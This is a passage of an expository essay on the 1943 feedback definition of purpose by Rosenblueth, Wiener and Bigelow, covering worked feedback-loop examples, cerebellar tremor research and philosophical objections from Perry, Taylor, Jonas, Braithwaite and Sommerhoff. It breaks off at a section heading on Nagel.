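# Defining purpose by negative feedback, and the objections to it

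## Purpose, operational definition and negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose based on negative feedback. They wanted to make the discredited word "teleological" usable again, and applied it to behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from a goal determines what the behaving thing does next. The seven-page paper applies this analysis to target-seeking torpedoes, cats chasing mice and people lifting a glass of water.

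### Why purpose was suspect

Teleology means describing or explaining something by its end, the outcome for the sake of which it happens. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things. The idea is much older, and philosophers in Aristotle's tradition call such an end a final cause.

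Final causes are a problem because they seem to come after their effects. Someone walks to the kitchen at eight o'clock and drinks a glass of water a minute later. The natural explanation for her walk is the drink, which had not happened when she set out. Taken literally, this explanation makes a later event cause an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that teleology had a bad name chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause later in time than its effect.

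In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry rejected the argument that direction in time doesn't matter in physics because a law lets you calculate the past from the future as easily as the future from the past. A falling body's present speed depends on how long it has been falling, not on whether it goes on falling, even though someone who knows its later speed can work backwards. Perry also argued that a regular outcome is not enough to make a process purposive. An event happens for the sake of a sequel only if it happens because it has that sequel and not some other. Energy tends to dissipate as heat, but no step of the dissipation occurs because it leads to the final state.

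Psychologists had a separate complaint. John B. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, declared psychology an objective natural science whose goal was to predict and control behaviour. He wanted to write it without words such as "consciousness", "mental states" or "mind". He argued partly from method. When a chemist cannot reproduce a result, colleagues blame the apparatus, but when a psychologist cannot reproduce an introspective finding, they blame his untrained introspection. An aim, as most people understand it, is something a person has in mind, so Watson's psychology excluded aims too.

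Some behaviourists added that the word "purpose" was empty even when used only to describe behaviour. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), Clark Hull approvingly quoted Albert Weiss's analogy with raindrops. Virtually every raindrop eventually reaches the ocean, by whatever route. One could call reaching the ocean its purpose, but this would only mean that virtually every raindrop gets there.

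The behaviourist Edward Tolman, however, kept the concept of purpose in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). He defined it by persistence and "docility", his word for teachableness, which experimenters could demonstrate even in a single-celled Paramecium. So by 1940 there was a precedent for looking for purpose in behaviour itself, but no agreement on which features of behaviour showed it.

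### Defining a word by a test

An operational definition says which observations or tests decide whether a term applies. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is synonymous with a set of operations. For example, we find the length of a house lot by laying a measuring rod along it end over end and counting how many times it goes. In Bridgman's view, this procedure fixes what "length" means, and the physicist has nothing further to know about it. He applied the same test to Newton's absolute time, which was supposed to flow regardless of anything external. Every way of measuring time compares one process with another, so Bridgman concluded that the phrase "absolute time" is meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that absolute time doesn't exist.

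Bridgman had practical reasons to worry about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what a figure for pressure could mean there. Psychologists soon borrowed the method. In his rat experiments, for instance, Tolman made hunger measurable by treating it as time since the last feeding.

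An operational definition of purpose is appealing because observers can test whether a torpedo turns when the ship turns, and whether the turn shrinks the gap, while they may never agree on whether it is really trying to hit the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues cite nobody in their 1943 paper, but they share Bridgman's concern with operational meaning. They first define purposeful behaviour broadly, as behaviour that one may interpret as directed to a goal, and then admit that this definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They claim precision only for the narrower class of behaviour controlled by its error relative to the goal.

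If the test in an operational definition is the whole meaning of a concept, though, nobody can ask whether it is a good test, because there is nothing else to check it against. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that question becomes interesting only when the concept has a broader meaning than its measurement, and Bridgman himself later conceded that his talk of synonymy, taken out of context, went too far. Defining purpose by feedback can likewise be read as a stipulation about how to use a word, which is safe from counterexamples but rather dull, or as an account of what purpose is, which is interesting but could be wrong. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow invite the second reading, since they say that the concept of purpose rests on our awareness of our own voluntary activity.

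In Bridgman's account of simultaneity, physicists before Einstein took it to be a property of the two events only. When they asked how anyone establishes it, they found an observer making measurements, and simultaneity became a relation between the events and that observer. An operational analysis can turn a property into a relation in this way without anybody intending it.

### Negative and positive feedback

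In feedback, some of a device's effect on its surroundings returns to the device as an input. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, explains the classic case, the governor that James Watt built for steam engines in 1788. Early engines sped up or slowed down whenever the boiler pressure or the workload changed. Watt mounted two metal balls on a vertical shaft that the engine turned. When the engine ran faster, the balls swung outwards and a linkage partly closed the steam valve, so the engine slowed. When it ran slower, gravity pulled the balls down and the valve opened.

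Negative feedback is control in which a system's deviation from some value produces changes that reduce the deviation. In an engine governor, the reference value is the speed towards which the loop drives the engine. The error signal is the quantity that represents the difference between the present value and the reference value, which in the governor is the position of the balls. Positive feedback increases a deviation. For example, when a microphone is too close to the loudspeaker it feeds, it picks up the amplified sound and the system amplifies it again, until the loudspeaker howls.

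No future event affects the governor. The speed at one moment moves the balls, the balls move the valve, and the valve changes the speed a moment later. The chapter credits Rosenblueth and colleagues with solving the old puzzle in 1943 by replacing a future cause with present causes that act in a circle. This gives them slightly too much credit, because they said that purposefulness was independent of causality altogether and left final causes outside the scope of their essay. The circular picture is still the best short explanation of why their teleology needs no backward causation.

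A loop with numbers shows what feedback can and cannot do. Let x(n) be the value of some variable at step n, g the reference value, and k the strength of the correction, which engineers call the gain:

x(n+1) = x(n) + k(g − x(n))

At each step the loop multiplies the error, g − x(n), by k and adds the result to the present value. For example, the loop could start at 10 with a reference value of 20.

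| Gain k | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | approaches 20 from below |
| 1.5 | 10 | 25 | 17.5 | 21.25 | overshoots, then settles |
| 2.2 | 10 | 32 | 5.6 | 37.28 | swings grow without limit |

The pattern follows from one line of algebra. Subtract both sides of the equation from g and you get

g − x(n+1) = (1 − k)(g − x(n))

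so every step multiplies the error by 1 − k. With k = 0.5 the error halves each time. With k = 1.5 the multiplier is −0.5, and the error halves while changing sign, which is the overshoot. With k = 2.2 it is −1.2, and each miss is a fifth larger than the one before. The loop closes in on 20 only when k lies between 0 and 2. At exactly 2 it bounces between 10 and 30 for ever.

If k is negative, say −0.5, the values run 10, 5, −2.5, always further from 20 and always on the same side of it. This is positive feedback in its simplest form. The loop with k = 2.2 also diverges, but its corrections all point towards 20 and are too big.

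Real control systems are also subject to interference. If a leak removes 1 unit at every step, the value would fall indefinitely without the loop. With k = 0.5 it settles at 18, where the error of 2 produces a correction of exactly 1. With k = 1.5 it settles at about 19.3. A stronger correction holds the value closer to the reference, but it also brings the loop nearer to the point where the value starts to swing more and more widely.

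Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, described the same trade-off in a ship's steering engine. Feedback makes the rudder follow the wheel almost regardless of load, but if the correction is delayed and too abrupt, the rudder overshoots one way, then further the other way, until the mechanism breaks down.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener came to the subject through the war. Galison (1994) relates in *The Ontology of the Enemy* that on 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services. Wiener soon joined Bigelow to work on anti-aircraft gunnery. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an aeroplane, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's current position would certainly miss, and one who assumed it would fly straight would miss any pilot who zigzagged.

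The pilot's freedom had limits, however. Wiener pointed out that too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious or break up the plane, that the controls took time to act, and that a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. His recent path could therefore help predict his next one. Wiener and Bigelow designed a machine to collect statistics on the previous tens of seconds of a flight and use them to extrapolate the plane's path.

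In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Najafi and Galison (2003) stress how this affected the designers' view of people. The calculation was the same whether a rocking motion came from the pilot, the airframe or the wind. Wiener treated pilot and plane together as one servomechanism, a self-correcting device like a thermostat or a homing torpedo, and he treated his own side's gunner the same way. The predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, which was too short to be useful given a shell's flight time.

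Predicting a path and correcting an error are different operations, but the human being at each end of the problem connected them. Wiener and Bigelow needed to know how people steer and aim, and they concluded that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary action. Wiener's example is picking up a pencil. A person wills to pick the pencil up, not to contract particular muscles, and from then on the amount by which it is not yet picked up shrinks at each stage. For that to happen, something must report the shortfall to the nervous system. Patients whose disease has destroyed their sense of where their limbs are cannot perform the act unless sight or some other sense makes up for the loss.

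If this was right, too much feedback should also do harm, as in the loop with k = 2.2. So Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disorder in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and then oscillates uncontrollably. He answered at once that there was. Physicians called it purpose tremor and often found it in patients with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The 1943 paper describes such a patient carrying a glass of water to his mouth. His hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills.

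Wiener called this a most significant confirmation. It is good evidence that some voluntary movement is controlled by feedback, because he and Bigelow had thought of the symptom before they knew of the disease. But the tremor cannot settle whether having a purpose consists in being controlled by feedback.

### Perry's version of 1917

The central idea was not new either. Perry had discussed a nearly identical thesis twenty-six years earlier, using the steam-engine governor and the thermostat as examples. In what he called "complementary adjustment", a system disturbed by its surroundings uses its own stored energy to cancel the disturbance and return to its earlier state. A candle flame does not meet this definition, since it does nothing to oppose a gust and recovers its shape only because the gust has stopped. A heating system with a thermostat does meet it, and Perry thought it irrelevant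 that people had designed the system.

Perry declined to call the heating system purposive. He allowed that the temperature set on the dial could intelligibly be described as good from the system's point of view. But he argued that the furnace lights because the room has cooled, according to a fixed rule, and that the steady temperature is merely the cumulative effect of that rule. The furnace would light because of the result only if the result itself determined whether it lit. Perry preferred to keep the word "purpose" for adjustment that is plastic and open to modification. He considered much the same machines as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), but disagreed with that paper about whether dependably reaching a result by correction is enough for purpose.

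Philosophers took up that disagreement from 1950 on, and three objections to the feedback definition have lasted. The first is that a goal is part of the description of a system, because whoever studies the system chooses which of its outcomes to count as the goal. The second is that a machine can serve a purpose without having one of its own, as a thermostat serves the people in a house. The third is that people search for things that are missing or have never existed, and no signal can come from such things to guide the search.

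## The 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues aim to classify behaviour and to show that purpose is an important concept. They divide behaviour into two classes, then divide one of those in two, and so on. "Purposeful" and "teleological" name classes at different levels, and much of the trouble with the paper comes from switching between them.

### From any change to prediction

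Rosenblueth and colleagues define an output as any change an object produces in its surroundings, and an input as any outside event that modifies the object. Their "behaviouristic method" is to study how outputs relate to inputs while ignoring what is inside the object. They define behaviour very broadly, as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a perfectly still object "behaves" in this sense if the things around it move. Rosenblueth and colleagues also thought the term too broad to be useful until adjectives narrowed it.

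The first division separates active from passive behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, even if it stored that energy earlier. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it only controls energy in the air. The scheme divides only active behaviour further, so a bird that circles in a rising current to get over a ridge cannot count as purposeful, however well it steers. This exclusion seems to be an accident of the scheme. The energy test also depends on where you draw the edge of the object. A steam governor alone mostly controls the steam's energy, but an engine, boiler and governor taken together run on their own fuel.

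Rosenblueth and colleagues divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. They reject the view that all machines are purposeful, and give three counterexamples. Designers build a roulette wheel to have no purpose. They build a clock for a purpose, and it runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but hitting something is not intrinsic to how it performs, because one can also fire it at random. By contrast, they call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and add that the word "servomechanism" was coined to name such machines.

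The next division is between behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. Rosenblueth and colleagues use "feedback" to mean only negative feedback, so they set aside the feedback in electrical amplifiers, which they call positive. Some amplifiers already used negative feedback, however. *The Engineering of Purpose* recounts how Harold Black of Bell Laboratories worked out in 1927 how to steady telephone amplifiers with it. The torpedo has negative feedback, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the retina to the brain and then to the muscles.

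Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat predicts one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the path of the stone, and shooting with a sling or a bow takes a higher order still. Prediction needs information about time and at least one dimension of space, so a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, since a scent tells it only about space. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals. It offers no experiment in support, but expresses the hope that the scheme would lead to increasingly complex tests of behaviour.

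Rosenblueth and colleagues also admit that each division picks out one feature arbitrarily and that behaviour could be sorted quite differently, for instance by whether output is proportional to input. They chose their divisions partly because they apply equally to machines and organisms. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the essay "erased the difference between machines, animals, and, indeed, humans". This is fair for broad classes of behaviour. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also list deep differences in structure, such as proteins against metals, and concede that no machine of their day could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary. They say only that no qualitative difference requiring a separate method of study had appeared so far.

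### "Purposeful" and "teleological"

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo reaches its goal when it hits the ship, and someone drinking reaches theirs when the glass is at their lips.

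The word "correlation" adds little to the definition. Taylor noted that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses it once and never defines it, and he took it to mean just that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a torpedo that runs out of fuel fifty metres from the ship has also reached a definite correlation with it. Contact is the goal, rather than stopping fifty metres away, because someone may interpret the torpedo's behaviour as directed to contact.

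The definition therefore depends on the phrase "may be interpreted", but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not say who does the interpreting or on what grounds. The sentence after the definition describes purposeless behaviour as behaviour that "is not interpreted" as directed to a goal. Suppose a beetle pushes a ball of dung across a field and nobody is watching. Its behaviour is purposeful because it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, yet also purposeless because nobody has interpreted it that way. The objection that goals depend on whoever describes the system starts from the phrase "may be interpreted".

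Rosenblueth and colleagues saw that the phrase was vague, and they defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. They said the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. As in Wiener's example of the pencil, a person selects a purpose, not a set of muscle movements. Stimulating the motor region of the brain produces a movement, but not a voluntary one. They thought this was because the stimulus triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose.

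The last step is a conjecture about why physiologists had failed to explain voluntary movement, and nothing in the paper tests it. If purpose in people is a fact about the nervous system, it remains unclear what the corresponding fact is in a torpedo, which has no nervous system and selects nothing. The appeal to awareness and the motor cortex also departs from the behaviouristic method, which was supposed to ignore what is inside the object.

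"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a narrower class more exactly. It calls purposeful behaviour teleological only if the error of the reaction controls it. The error is the difference between the object's state at any time and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". This definition is more precise about how behaviour is controlled, since an experimenter can test whether error controls a torpedo's course. But it is no more precise than the earlier definition about what the goal is, because the error can't be measured until the final state is known, and identifying that state is still a matter of interpretation.

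*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* is also ambiguous about the word "teleological". It first restricts the word to purposeful reactions that are controlled by error, and then says that teleological behaviour becomes synonymous with behaviour controlled by negative feedback. On the first reading, teleological behaviour must still pass the vague test for purpose, and the word is a useful label for one kind of purposeful behaviour. On the second, the vague test drops out, and Perry's thermostatic heating system is teleological whether or not anybody cares to interpret it as directed to a goal. That is a bold thesis about purpose. Taylor attacked nearly all of these definitions, and *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, the reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, began by remarking that there seemed to be little in the 1943 paper to which he did not object.

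### Purpose without feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because an object cannot attain a goal unless some signals from the goal direct it at some time. The paper then immediately describes purposeful behaviour that has no feedback and gives it a separate branch in its diagram, which apparently contradicts the earlier statement.

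The words "at some time" do not resolve the difficulty, because looking at the goal beforehand is not negative feedback as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines it. The snake looks at the frog before it strikes, so signals from the frog do direct the strike, although none arrive while it is under way. Non-feedback behaviour could then be defined as behaviour with no signals in its course. But if the frog hops 4 centimetres to the side after the strike has begun, the snake misses by 4 centimetres, because it measured the frog's position only once, before striking, and does not correct its movement as the error grows.

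A series of strikes can form a feedback loop even though no single strike contains one, because a snake that misses may use the miss to aim its next strike. Counting the whole series would make some strikes purposeful under the definition, but a strike's purposefulness would then depend on how long a stretch of behaviour the observer included. A snake that catches the frog on its first strike would also have no error to correct.

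Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's other example is harder to defend. They describe a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. No signal from the goal reaches it. The person who aimed the machine may have received such signals, but so may a person aiming a gun, and they had excluded the gun because attaining a goal is not intrinsic to its performance. They never explain why the aimed machine counts as purposeful and the gun does not.

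One of the two claims must therefore be false. If purpose requires feedback during the act, the class of non-feedback purposeful behaviour is empty, and a snake striking at its prey has no purpose. If it does not, feedback is one way of pursuing a goal, and a better one when the goal is moving, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow remark. The second option is more believable and fits their diagram. But it also means that the paper does not define purpose by feedback, because the snake's strike and the torpedo's run have in common only that one may interpret both as directed to a goal.

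Human movement supports the second option too. The review *Cerebellar syndromes* describes an experiment in which Hore and colleagues had people bend the elbow quickly, as if to touch the nose. The biceps bends the arm and the triceps then brakes it. In healthy people the triceps starts to contract before the bending has stretched it, so the braking is anticipatory, not a reflex. Touching your nose on request is clearly purposeful, yet part of its control is set in advance.

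"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" bases its claim that the snake lacks feedback on the speed of nerve impulses, which is a fact about the snake's insides. The behaviouristic test would be to move the frog during the strike and see whether the snake's head follows.

The other phrase that matters for later objections is "signals from the goal". It fits a goal-object that gives off light or sound, such as a lamp or a ship, but not the goal of Watt's governor. That goal is a state, the engine's proper speed, which gives off nothing. The governor's balls respond to the engine's actual speed, and the linkage's setup fixes the reference value. When "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" restates its definition at the end, it mentions only error, and a loop can have an error signal without receiving anything from its goal. The two descriptions are equivalent for a torpedo chasing a real ship, but they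 differ when there is no ship, and the objection about missing goal-objects is much stronger against the phrase than against the definition by error.

### The machine that overshoots and the patient who spills

Rosenblueth and colleagues use a characteristic failure of feedback to connect machines with people. They imagine a machine that steers by light towards a moving lamp and, like Wiener's rudder, overshoots further each time until it misses. They say that inadequately damped feedback becomes positive for certain frequencies of oscillation. For example, if a correction arrives half a swing late, the machine is already swinging back, and the correction pushes it further that way.

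A small change to the loop from the previous section shows the effect. Let the loop respond to the error of one step ago:

x(n+1) = x(n) + k(g − x(n−1))

The reference value is again 20, and the variable has been sitting at 10.

| Gain k | Error used | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | current | 22 | 19.6 | 20.08 | 19.98 | 20.00 |
| 1.2 | one step old | 22 | 34 | 31.6 | 14.8 | 0.88 |
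| 0.5 | current | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 19.69 |
| 0.5 | one step old | 15 | 20 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 21.25 |

With a gain of 1.2, the loop settles almost at once if its information is current, but swings more and more widely if the information is one step old. If e(n) is the error at step n and k is the gain, the delayed loop obeys e(n+1) = e(n) − k·e(n−1). Substituting e(n) = rⁿ gives r² − r + k = 0. For any k above 1/4, both roots are complex with magnitude √k, so the error oscillates and its swings scale by √k at each step. The swings grow once k passes 1, whereas without the delay they grow only once k passes 2. The delay also makes the loop with k = 0.5 overshoot, which it did not do before.

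"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this picture "strikingly similar" to the cerebellar patient with his glass of water. It tentatively suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement.

An analogy like this is a good source of hypotheses, because it gives a reason to look for a feedback loop in the nervous system and for a fault in its damping. It cannot show what the fault is, because correcting too strongly and correcting too late both produce growing swings. Wiener recalled that he and Rosenblueth regarded the paper as only a plan for a large body of experiments.

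Later experiments have separated the possibilities. In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020) had 11 patients and 11 people of similar age follow an unpredictable moving dot with a cursor they controlled with the elbow. Without telling them, the experimenters made the cursor move 35% more or 35% less than the hand. Patients adjusted their movements about as much as healthy people did, so they were using visual feedback. In the models that fitted best, both groups corrected with equal strength, but patients received feedback about their own movement 141 to 183 milliseconds late. The healthy group's delay was zero, which suggests that they were predicting where their hand was or sensing it faster than by sight. In another experiment, the team altered the cursor's motion to compensate for the patients' lag, and they overshot and undershot less.

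Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, tested 17 patients and 18 others in virtual reality. They moved the target and jittered the cursor to separate error correction from feedforward control, the part of a movement planned from the target alone. Patients' error correction was slower (144 milliseconds against 123) and about a quarter weaker. Their feedforward control was later still, at 245 milliseconds against 185. When the team simulated patients with normal correction strength, tracking got slightly worse, so the weakness may be a way of coping with the delay. As in the last row of the table, a weak correction can still overshoot if it comes late.

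These two studies are small and disagree about whether patients' corrections are weaker, but neither found that patients correct too strongly. The findings support Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of the tremor fairly well, since late feedback is also poorly damped feedback. They support the account of the cerebellum less well, since patients keep a working feedback loop and seem to have lost timing and prediction.

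The patient is also an awkward case for anyone who identifies purpose with negative feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that the water will spill and "the purpose will not be fulfilled", which implies that he has a purpose throughout. Yet by the paper's own account, his feedback may have stopped being negative by the time his hand is swinging, even though he still wants to drink.

### Teleology and determinism

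Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that teleology in their sense is opposed only to non-teleology, and that both teleological and non-teleological systems are deterministic wherever determinism applies. People had often set teleology against determinism, the view that earlier conditions fix everything that happens later, because if the end draws events towards itself, earlier conditions seem not to fix everything.

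The loop in the table is a feedback loop even though you can calculate every later value once you know the starting values, g and k. The definition doesn't require determinism to be true, either. If you add a random nudge at each step, the loop still corrects for it, although nobody can then calculate its exact path.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also claims that purposefulness is independent of causality, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. It argues that teleology and causality share only a time axis, because causality is a one-way functional relationship and teleology is concerned with behaviour. But it defines an input as an event that modifies the object, and it requires that error control the behaviour. "Modify" and "control" are causal words. If a torpedo's rudder moved as the error did only by luck, the torpedo would not be under feedback control. It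 is more accurate to say that the definition requires ordinary causes but does not require any cause to come after its effect.

This removes one old objection to purpose but gives no positive reason to accept the new account. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is as deterministic as a torpedo and reaches its end point just as reliably. Whether the definition distinguishes them depends on what counts as control by error.

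## Telling goal-seeking from merely settling down

A steel ball released on the side of a bowl of syrup slides slowly to the bottom. It does so from any starting point in the bowl, and it returns if you push it aside with a spoon. Hardly anyone would say that the ball has a purpose, but its motion obeys the same equation as a feedback loop. Anyone who defines purpose by feedback therefore has to say what the ball lacks.

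### The ball and the loop

Let x be the ball's horizontal position and g the position of the lowest point of the bowl. Near the bottom, a smooth round bowl has almost the shape of an arc of a circle with some radius R, and its slope at x is about (g − x)/R. If W is the ball's weight in the syrup, gravity drives it inwards along the slope with a force of about W(g − x)/R. The syrup resists with a force equal to the ball's speed times some constant c. In thick syrup these forces balance almost immediately, which gives

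dx/dt = K(g − x), where K = W/(cR)

The numerical loop in the first section added k(g − x) to its value at each step. If the steps get shorter and the corrections shrink in proportion, the loop turns into this equation. With K at about 0.7 per second, the ball's distance from the bottom halves every second, just as the loop with a gain of 0.5 halved its error at each step.

Interference shifts the point where both settle. A gentle sideways current in the syrup makes the ball settle slightly off the bottom, where the slope cancels the current, just as the leaking loop settled at 18 instead of 20. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature also follows the equation, with temperature in place of position.

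Suppose a small motorised cart measures its distance from a chalk mark and drives towards the mark at a speed proportional to that distance. A graph of its position against time would look the same as the ball's, so we can't identify purpose from the equation alone.

Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the ball. Its energy came from whoever lifted it onto the side of the bowl, so they would class its behaviour as passive, like that of a thrown stone, and in their scheme only active behaviour can be purposeful. But this exclusion has nothing to do with feedback, and it does not rule out things that use their own energy and still merely run down.

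One difference between the ball and the loop can show up in behaviour. A loop that corrects too strongly or too late produces growing swings, as Wiener's ship's rudder did. A ball in a motionless bowl can't do this, however thin the syrup, because it would need energy from outside to climb higher on each swing. But a well-adjusted loop never produces growing swings, so you would have to put it out of adjustment to tell it from the ball.

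### Jonas on clocks, planets and magnets

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1953) raised this kind of objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics*. Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the new science of control and communication. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas held that cybernetics failed as a naturalistic theory of teleology, and that the reality of purpose rests on phenomenology, the study of lived experience, rather than on scientific explanation. His counterexamples do not depend on that broader view.

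Some objections concern the idea that a goal is a final condition. Jonas argued that if a goal is where motion ends, then death is the goal of life and a run-down spring is the goal of a clock. The clock is an awkward example for Rosenblueth and colleagues, who had used it to illustrate a machine with no final condition. That is true of the hands, which keep going round, but the spring does have a final condition, which it reliably reaches unless somebody winds it. Clocks and animals also draw on their own stores of energy, so their behaviour is active.

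These examples refute a definition based only on a final condition, but they are weaker objections to one based on control by error. A clock's escapement lets the spring unwind at a nearly constant rate, so what the clock does next depends little on how far the spring still has to unwind. If you feed a starving dog, nothing in the dog works to put it back on course for death. A defender of the feedback definition can therefore drop the word "final" and keep the requirement that error controls behavior. Dropping the word also improves the definition, since an engine governor holds a speed and does not bring anything to an end.

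Jonas's other examples are harder to answer, because in them an object's distance from another body does affect what happens next. A planet is always falling towards the sun, and the pull on it depends on its distance. A torpedo magnetically attracted to a ship could follow the ship round a bend and hit it. But both objects simply go where the force takes them, without correcting their course.

Jonas distinguished a steered torpedo from a magnetic one by how each is powered. A steered torpedo receives a small signal from the ship, such as the sound of the ship's engines, and this signal directs a separate source of energy, the torpedo's own motor. In the magnetic torpedo, the ship's pull both guides the torpedo and moves it.

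An engineer could test this distinction. Swapping the wires between a steered torpedo's microphones and its rudder would make it run away from the ship at full speed. Cutting them would leave it running at the same speed without aiming at anything. Neither can be done to the magnetic torpedo, because the force that points it at the ship also moves it. Without that force, the torpedo coasts to a stop.

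A separate source of energy is not enough for goal-seeking. In a mousetrap, a light touch on the plate releases a strong spring, but the trap corrects nothing. Jonas gives a good physical account of the difference between steering towards something and falling towards it, though he did not think that the steered torpedo has a purpose of its own.

### Braithwaite's plasticity

Other philosophers and scientists tried to describe what the ball lacks without purposive words. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, groups their proposals under the name "system-property theory", which the American philosopher Ernest Nagel used. On this theory, a system's goal-directedness consists in its present organisation and behaviour. The biologist E. S. Russell had already described goal-directed behaviour in 1945 as activity that persists, uses alternative means and gets results despite difficulties.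 But he still used the words "goal" and "end", which the system-property theorists wanted to avoid.

R. B. Braithwaite, a philosopher at Cambridge, defined plastic behaviour in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). A system's field conditions are everything outside it that affects the outcome. Together with the system's initial state, they determine a chain of causes and effects, which may or may not end in a given result. For a given initial state, Braithwaite called the collection of all sets of field conditions that lead to that result the variancy. He called the behaviour plastic if the variancy contains more than one set of conditions.

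Tugby's example is a falcon, which makes its way to nearby prey from wherever in a field you put it. The definition fits the falcon well, but it also fits the ball in the bowl, which reaches the bottom from any starting point and under countless pushes. It fits Weiss's raindrops too, since they reach the ocean by many routes. If plasticity were enough for purpose, we would find purpose nearly everywhere.

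Plasticity can still be one part of a definition of teleology. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, bases his definition on Braithwaite's concept of plasticity, but he wants to define something that mainstream physicalists would probably say does not exist. Physicalists all accept that balls roll to the bottoms of bowls, so plasticity alone cannot be what he is defining.

Plasticity is usually paired with persistence. Tugby calls a system persistent with respect to an outcome if, within a certain range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to that outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, illustrate this by contrasting a thrown ball with a bacterium swimming up a food gradient. A ball deflected by a gust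 of wind does not return to its original path, whereas the bacterium constantly strays and recovers.

Persistence excludes the thrown ball, but it is much less clear that it excludes the ball in the bowl. If that ball is pushed from 1 cm to 2 cm away from the bottom, it moves inwards twice as fast. The definition ought to settle whether this counts as a compensating change or just as more sliding.

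### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) contains a more intricate definition. It involves three times and four things:

- an earlier event or condition, which Sommerhoff called the coenetic variable (from the Greek for "common")
- a state of the surroundings at a later time
- a response of the system at that same later time
- an outcome later still, the focal condition

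The response is directively correlated with the surroundings if two requirements hold. First, changing the coenetic variable within some range must change both the surroundings and the response. Second, each resulting pair of surroundings and response must lead to the outcome, while mismatched pairs must not.

Anti-aircraft fire of the kind Wiener worked on is a clear example. The coenetic variable is the aeroplane's path over the last few seconds, which affects both where the plane will be when the shell arrives and where the gunner aims. The shell hits if the aim matches the plane's future position and misses otherwise. A different path would have changed both the aim and the position, but with a good predictor they would still have matched.

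Directive correlation doesn't require information about the error to return to the gun while the shell is in the air. It therefore covers a snake's strike at a frog. The 1943 paper called such a strike purposeful, although it also claimed that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. The frog's position before the strike affects both where the frog will be a moment later and where the snake aims. If the frog hops during the strike, its position no longer matches the snake's aim, and the snake misses.

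It is harder to say what the definition implies about the ball. In a fixed bowl, only the ball's position and motion vary, and nothing in the surroundings changes for them to match. But suppose someone slides the bowl 5 cm along the table. This moves the lowest point and changes the ball's motion, and the ball is soon at the bottom again. If you choose the times suitably, that is a directive correlation. The index to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's private journal also lists, under *Directive correlation*, notes from 1961 on getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation.

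### Nagel's independent variables

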